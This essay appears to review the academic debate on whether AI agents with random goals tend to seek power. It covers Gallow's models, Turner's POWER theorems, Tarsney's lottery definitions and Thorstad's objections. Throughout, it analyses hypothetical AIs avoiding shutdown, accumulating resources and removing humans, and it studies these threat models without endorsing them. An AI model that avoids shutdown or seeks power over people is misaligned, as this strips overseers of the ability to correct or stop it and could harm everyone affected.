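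Whether a Sia should seek more options also depends on what it would have to give up to get them. Gallow imagines a Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would give it more choices later, but would be irrational because it would delay the milk. The example shows that options can be worth having without being worth pursuing. It doesn't cancel the general tendency to keep options open, because random desires include many that favour delay as well as many that oppose it.

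### Would it want humans out of the way?

Gallow argues that a future without people might leave Sia fewer choices, because "other deliberative agents tend to force more decisions". If Sia shares the world with people, it has to decide how to respond to their offers, requests and threats. As with the light switches, this argument depends on counting every decision equally. People can also take choices away from Sia, including all of them at once by switching it off, and Gallow does not estimate which effect is larger.

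On the forum, one reader argued that Sia's tendencies should favour getting rid of other agents, which would make the world more predictable, and also favour survival and resources, which would give it more choices. Gallow first replied that a tendency need not make an act likely. If Sia had a thousand plans to choose from and was twice as likely as average to pick one that killed everybody, it would still pick that plan only 0.2% of the time. This reply is fair for any one plan, but it is weaker if a large share of the thousand plans involve getting rid of people, since their probabilities add up.

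Gallow added that the tendencies might conflict. Even if killing everyone left less to chance, which he doubted, it might also leave Sia with fewer choices, and he had no sense of which effect would be larger in a real decision. Another reader objected that people are not random noise, since they often act predictably, like any other physical system that is hard to control. The first reader agreed but thought a world with fewer agents would still be easier to control.

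The first reader also doubted that the models matched reality and suggested checking them against cases of people behaving in instrumentally rational ways. Gallow replied that his account of rationality was standard expected utility theory, and that the place to object was how he spread probability over desires. Out of charity to Bostrom's thesis, he had chosen the most natural spread he could think of, and he asked what a better one would be. A different commenter thought the only non-arbitrary spread was the one produced by the training that developers actually use. On that view, even the 80% in Take or Wait depends on Gallow's chosen spread, and a trained AI might wait far more often or hardly ever.

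## How do Gallow's results compare with Turner's power-seeking theorems?

Gallow's results are compatible with the theorems that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved three years earlier in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, and in simple cases the two sets of results give the same numbers. The theorems seem to contradict Gallow's denial because they show that in many environments, including many where an agent can be shut down, most goals make it optimal to seek power.

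### States, rewards and POWER

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. At each step, the agent sees which of finitely many states it is in and takes an action. The next state depends on both, and perhaps on chance. A reward function R gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is there. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy maximizes expected total discounted reward.

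Turner et al.'s running example has a start state with three exits. One leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. Going right leads to two states, and the agent can stay in either one or move between them. Going left also leads to two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must return to it on the next step after visiting the other.

POWER measures how well an agent in a given state could do at a range of goals. If V*(s, γ) is the discounted total that an optimal policy earns from state s, then

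POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average is over some probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns a total over time into a figure per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has POWER 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent collects the same reward forever. A state on the right has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. The left-hand state where the agent can stay has POWER of about 0.58 when γ is close to 1. This is less than 2/3 because, if the other left-hand state is better, the agent can be there only every second step.

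### Counting rearranged goals

These figures depend on the distribution. If we were certain that the agent would be rewarded only for being shut down, shutdown would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold whatever reward function we start with. They consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states and count how many of the resulting reward functions favour each action.

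One of their theorems applies when the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, once we relabel the states, and the agent has no other way of reaching either set. If we rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many of the resulting reward functions as the other action. To prove this, suppose going right leaves more options than going left. Whenever going left is strictly better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes going right strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so those favouring left can't outnumber those favouring right.

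Turner's main theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, which depends only on where they end up. Most reward functions give such an agent a reason not to end up in any particular state if it could stay in several others. Since shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, the agent tends to avoid it altogether. In Pac-Man, with rewards for states instead of the usual score, it tends to avoid running straight into a ghost.

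*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the "at least as many" claim. Suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and values these endings at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest value in two of the six possible assignments and a fruit does in the other four, so twice as many assignments favour survival. In general, if we can turn each reward function that favours one set of outcomes into n that favour another set, without producing any duplicates, then at least n times as many reward functions favour the second set.

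Turner and Tadepalli also dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. Their theorem requires only a decision procedure that we can redirect from one outcome to another by changing its settings. They call this property retargetability. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, far more final screens are possible if the player leaves the first room, so a procedure that picks the highest-reward final screen will leave for most reward functions. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to learn to leave the room, whatever reward function it is given. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable and will therefore show stronger power-seeking tendencies.

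The theorems' implications for trained systems are less clear. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents in most real tasks can't see the whole state. Turner and Tadepalli add that reward modifies a network during training but doesn't ensure that it will pursue reward in new situations. In a later version of the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues note that a reward function sometimes roughly describes a trained agent's goals, as in chess with a reward for winning, but sometimes doesn't.

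Turner and colleagues' closest claim to Bostrom's is an unproven conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER would disempower others.

### Why both results can be true

Gallow's Proposition 3, the coin-toss result, compares acts or complete plans whose consequences are fixed. Turner and colleagues compare actions assuming that the agent acts optimally afterward. In their small environment, an agent with random rewards is equally likely to prefer shutdown or a particular state on the right. But it will choose shutdown over going right only if it prefers shutdown to both states there. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution and the agent cares only about the long run, the probability of that is one in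 three.

This calculation gives both the two-in-three chance that Sia keeps its desires in the two-prize example and the right-hand states' POWER of 2/3. A new uniform draw falls below any given value x with probability x, so the average of the best of m draws equals the chance that this best draw beats one more. Both are m/(m + 1).

Gallow and Turner's group mean different things by "most" goals. Gallow gives desires a probability distribution in which the values of different worlds are independent. Turner and colleagues count rearrangements, and their count gives a probability only if we think every rearrangement is equally likely. Neither assumption implies the other. If an agent wants exactly one outcome, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one, the rearrangements are equally likely but the values aren't independent. If we are much less certain how Sia feels about one world than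 about the others, Gallow's conditions can still hold, but the rearrangements are not equally likely.

Another difference is that Turner's rewards attach to states, so the agent is indifferent to which action brought it to a state, whereas in Gallow's grand worlds it may care about the act itself. Suppose an agent will pull one of two levers at each of ten successive moments. It first chooses between a working machine, where every sequence of pulls gives a different result, and a broken one, where the pulls do nothing. If it cares only about results, it compares the best of 1,024 results with a single one, and with independent, identically distributed scores it picks the working machine 99.9% of the time. If it cares about the whole history, including which levers it pulled, each machine offers 1,024 histories and the agent is equally likely to pick either machine.

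When desires attach to whole histories, a tendency to have more acts available can remain even though the tendency to control the world disappears. An agent that dies loses its options, but being locked up does not reduce their number, because the agent can still make as many different movements as before.

An example from Turner and Tadepalli shows how much depends on whether we count moves or final outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless its first move is to climb down. There are four other first moves, so a procedure that we can redirect among moves will choose one of those for most settings, and the player will die. A procedure that we can redirect among final outcomes will tend to climb down, because far more outcomes are available to a living player.

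Gallow and Turner therefore both find a tendency to keep options open, though only Turner and colleagues call it seeking power. Even on their definition, the agent doesn't always tend to choose the action that gives it more POWER. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three final states, while another leads to a state from which it can reach only two of the three. With uniform rewards, the first state has POWER 3/4 and the second 2/3. But going through the first state is a detour unless the agent wants the one final state it can't reach from the second, so the first action is optimal only a third of the time.

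### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Tarsney gives the main reply to Gallow's denial, defining power without assuming rewards that add up over time. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery over those outcomes, and it has more power when it can bring about a larger set of lotteries. Tarsney defines a random agent as one whose utilities are equally likely to be assigned to the outcomes in any order. The utilities need not be independent, and the only pattern ruled out is indifference to everything.

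On the simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, because no agent loses by having more options and some gain. A more demanding definition requires the larger set of lotteries to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Whatever lottery an agent would have chosen from the smaller set, it can then shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so a random agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

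Tarsney also considers definitions that, like those of Turner and colleagues, allow relabelling, so that the amount of control matters but not which outcomes the agent controls. If the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, random agents choose the larger set at least half the time, and sometimes exactly half, as in the three-lottery example in the previous section. If the larger set also extends beyond that copy in every direction, they choose it more than half the time, but not always.

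These definitions cover information and resources as well as survival. Free information never reduces power, since the agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Tarsney applies the more demanding definition to money, energy and computing power by assuming that they help with *any* end, and admits that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". This is the assumption Gallow has most reason to dispute, because an agent that spends time gathering resources gives up the futures in which it does something else with that time.

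Gallow objected that a suitable definition of power makes its usefulness trivial. Tarsney accepts that the proofs are elementary but points out that if a position extends an agent's lotteries in every direction, any agent with preferences will accept some small probability of a bad outcome to reach it. How large a risk the agent will accept depends on what it wants.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so these definitions often don't rank them. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what random agents tend to choose. The proof uses two branches, illustrated here with ten outcomes. On the first, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other nine equally likely. On the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome of its choice to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

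An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 prefers the first branch, which is worth 1 to it, while the second is worth 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second branch, which is worth 1/4 to it, while the first is worth 1/9. Which branch random agents tend to choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from not knowing their goals.

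This matters less when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position is better for any agent. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, since a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small difference to how well an agent can expect to do. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of dominating the world than about one among many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other things it might want.

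One agent's power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer.

### Can one act's options include another's?

In a grand-world decision, each world can result from only one act. No world that might follow seizing power could also follow leaving it alone, so neither act's set of lotteries can contain the other's. Absolute power is also impossible, because an agent that has acted one way can no longer bring about a world in which it acted otherwise. Tarsney's results that don't use relabelling therefore don't apply to the decisions Gallow mostly considers.

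The results with relabelling can apply if we consider only the outcomes each branch can reach, because a branch that reaches only some of the outcomes can't extend in every direction through the space of all lotteries. Tarsney's example already requires this restriction, since it compares a free choice between two outcomes with an even gamble over two others.

Moving to grand worlds weakens the tendency to keep options open but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent can either choose freely among three outcomes or take an even lottery over the same three. If it cares only about the outcome, it is certain to choose freely. Now suppose that getting an outcome by choice and getting it by lottery count as different worlds, and that the six worlds get independent scores from one normal distribution. The agent then chooses freely about 81% of the time. An agent that cares mostly about outcomes and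 only slightly about its own acts is close to certain to choose freely.

Tarsney raises a similar issue about agents that dislike seeking power. If an agent might have an arbitrarily strong aversion to some act, we can't be certain that it will choose that act, however useful. But if we know nothing about its preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so Tarsney expects the weaker tendencies to hold. The 81% figure supports this, since the random scores already allow for both attraction and aversion.

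### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports fears of catastrophe. Those fears depend on what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue some goal to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Money is useful for most of what people want, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about others. Similarly, an agent might like to keep its options open without being willing to destroy anyone to do so. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why an AI that was trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would be trying.

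In a second objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. With 98 states in Dreamland and only the two right-hand states as an alternative, an agent that cares about the long run and has independent, identically distributed rewards would choose Dreamland 98% of the time. If that is right, developers could make AIs safe by offering them Dreamland. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

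A defender of the theorems can accept that similar states should have similar rewards and count only the differences that the agent's goals respond to. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this when they consider rewards that depend only on which items a player holds at the end. Such a player would have no reason to visit a thousand empty rooms added to the temple, but it could still get access to swords by leaving the first room. The defender then has to say which differences a real AI would care about.

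Similarly, on Thorstad's reading, Gallow shows that we can't predict dangerous power-seeking without substantive assumptions about an agent's nature and motivations, and the objections to Turner's theorems identify some of the missing assumptions. Thorstad also cites Gallow's suggestion that getting rid of people might leave an AI with fewer options, but this relies on the kind of counting that the Dreamland objection rejects.

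The last objection is that we learn little about actual agents by rearranging their goals. An agent that values shutdown most will choose shutdown, however many rearrangements of its values favour something else. Thorstad compares this with someone who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values the person places on those two acts would produce a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible acts increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making the person any more likely to commit one.

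Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Retargetability gives a defender a stronger answer. Developers want general systems that they can direct to many different tasks, so people might really use some of the alternative settings. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would also give a trained agent different internal goals. If so, the count would describe agents that developers could build, but we still wouldn't know how often they would build the ones that seek power.
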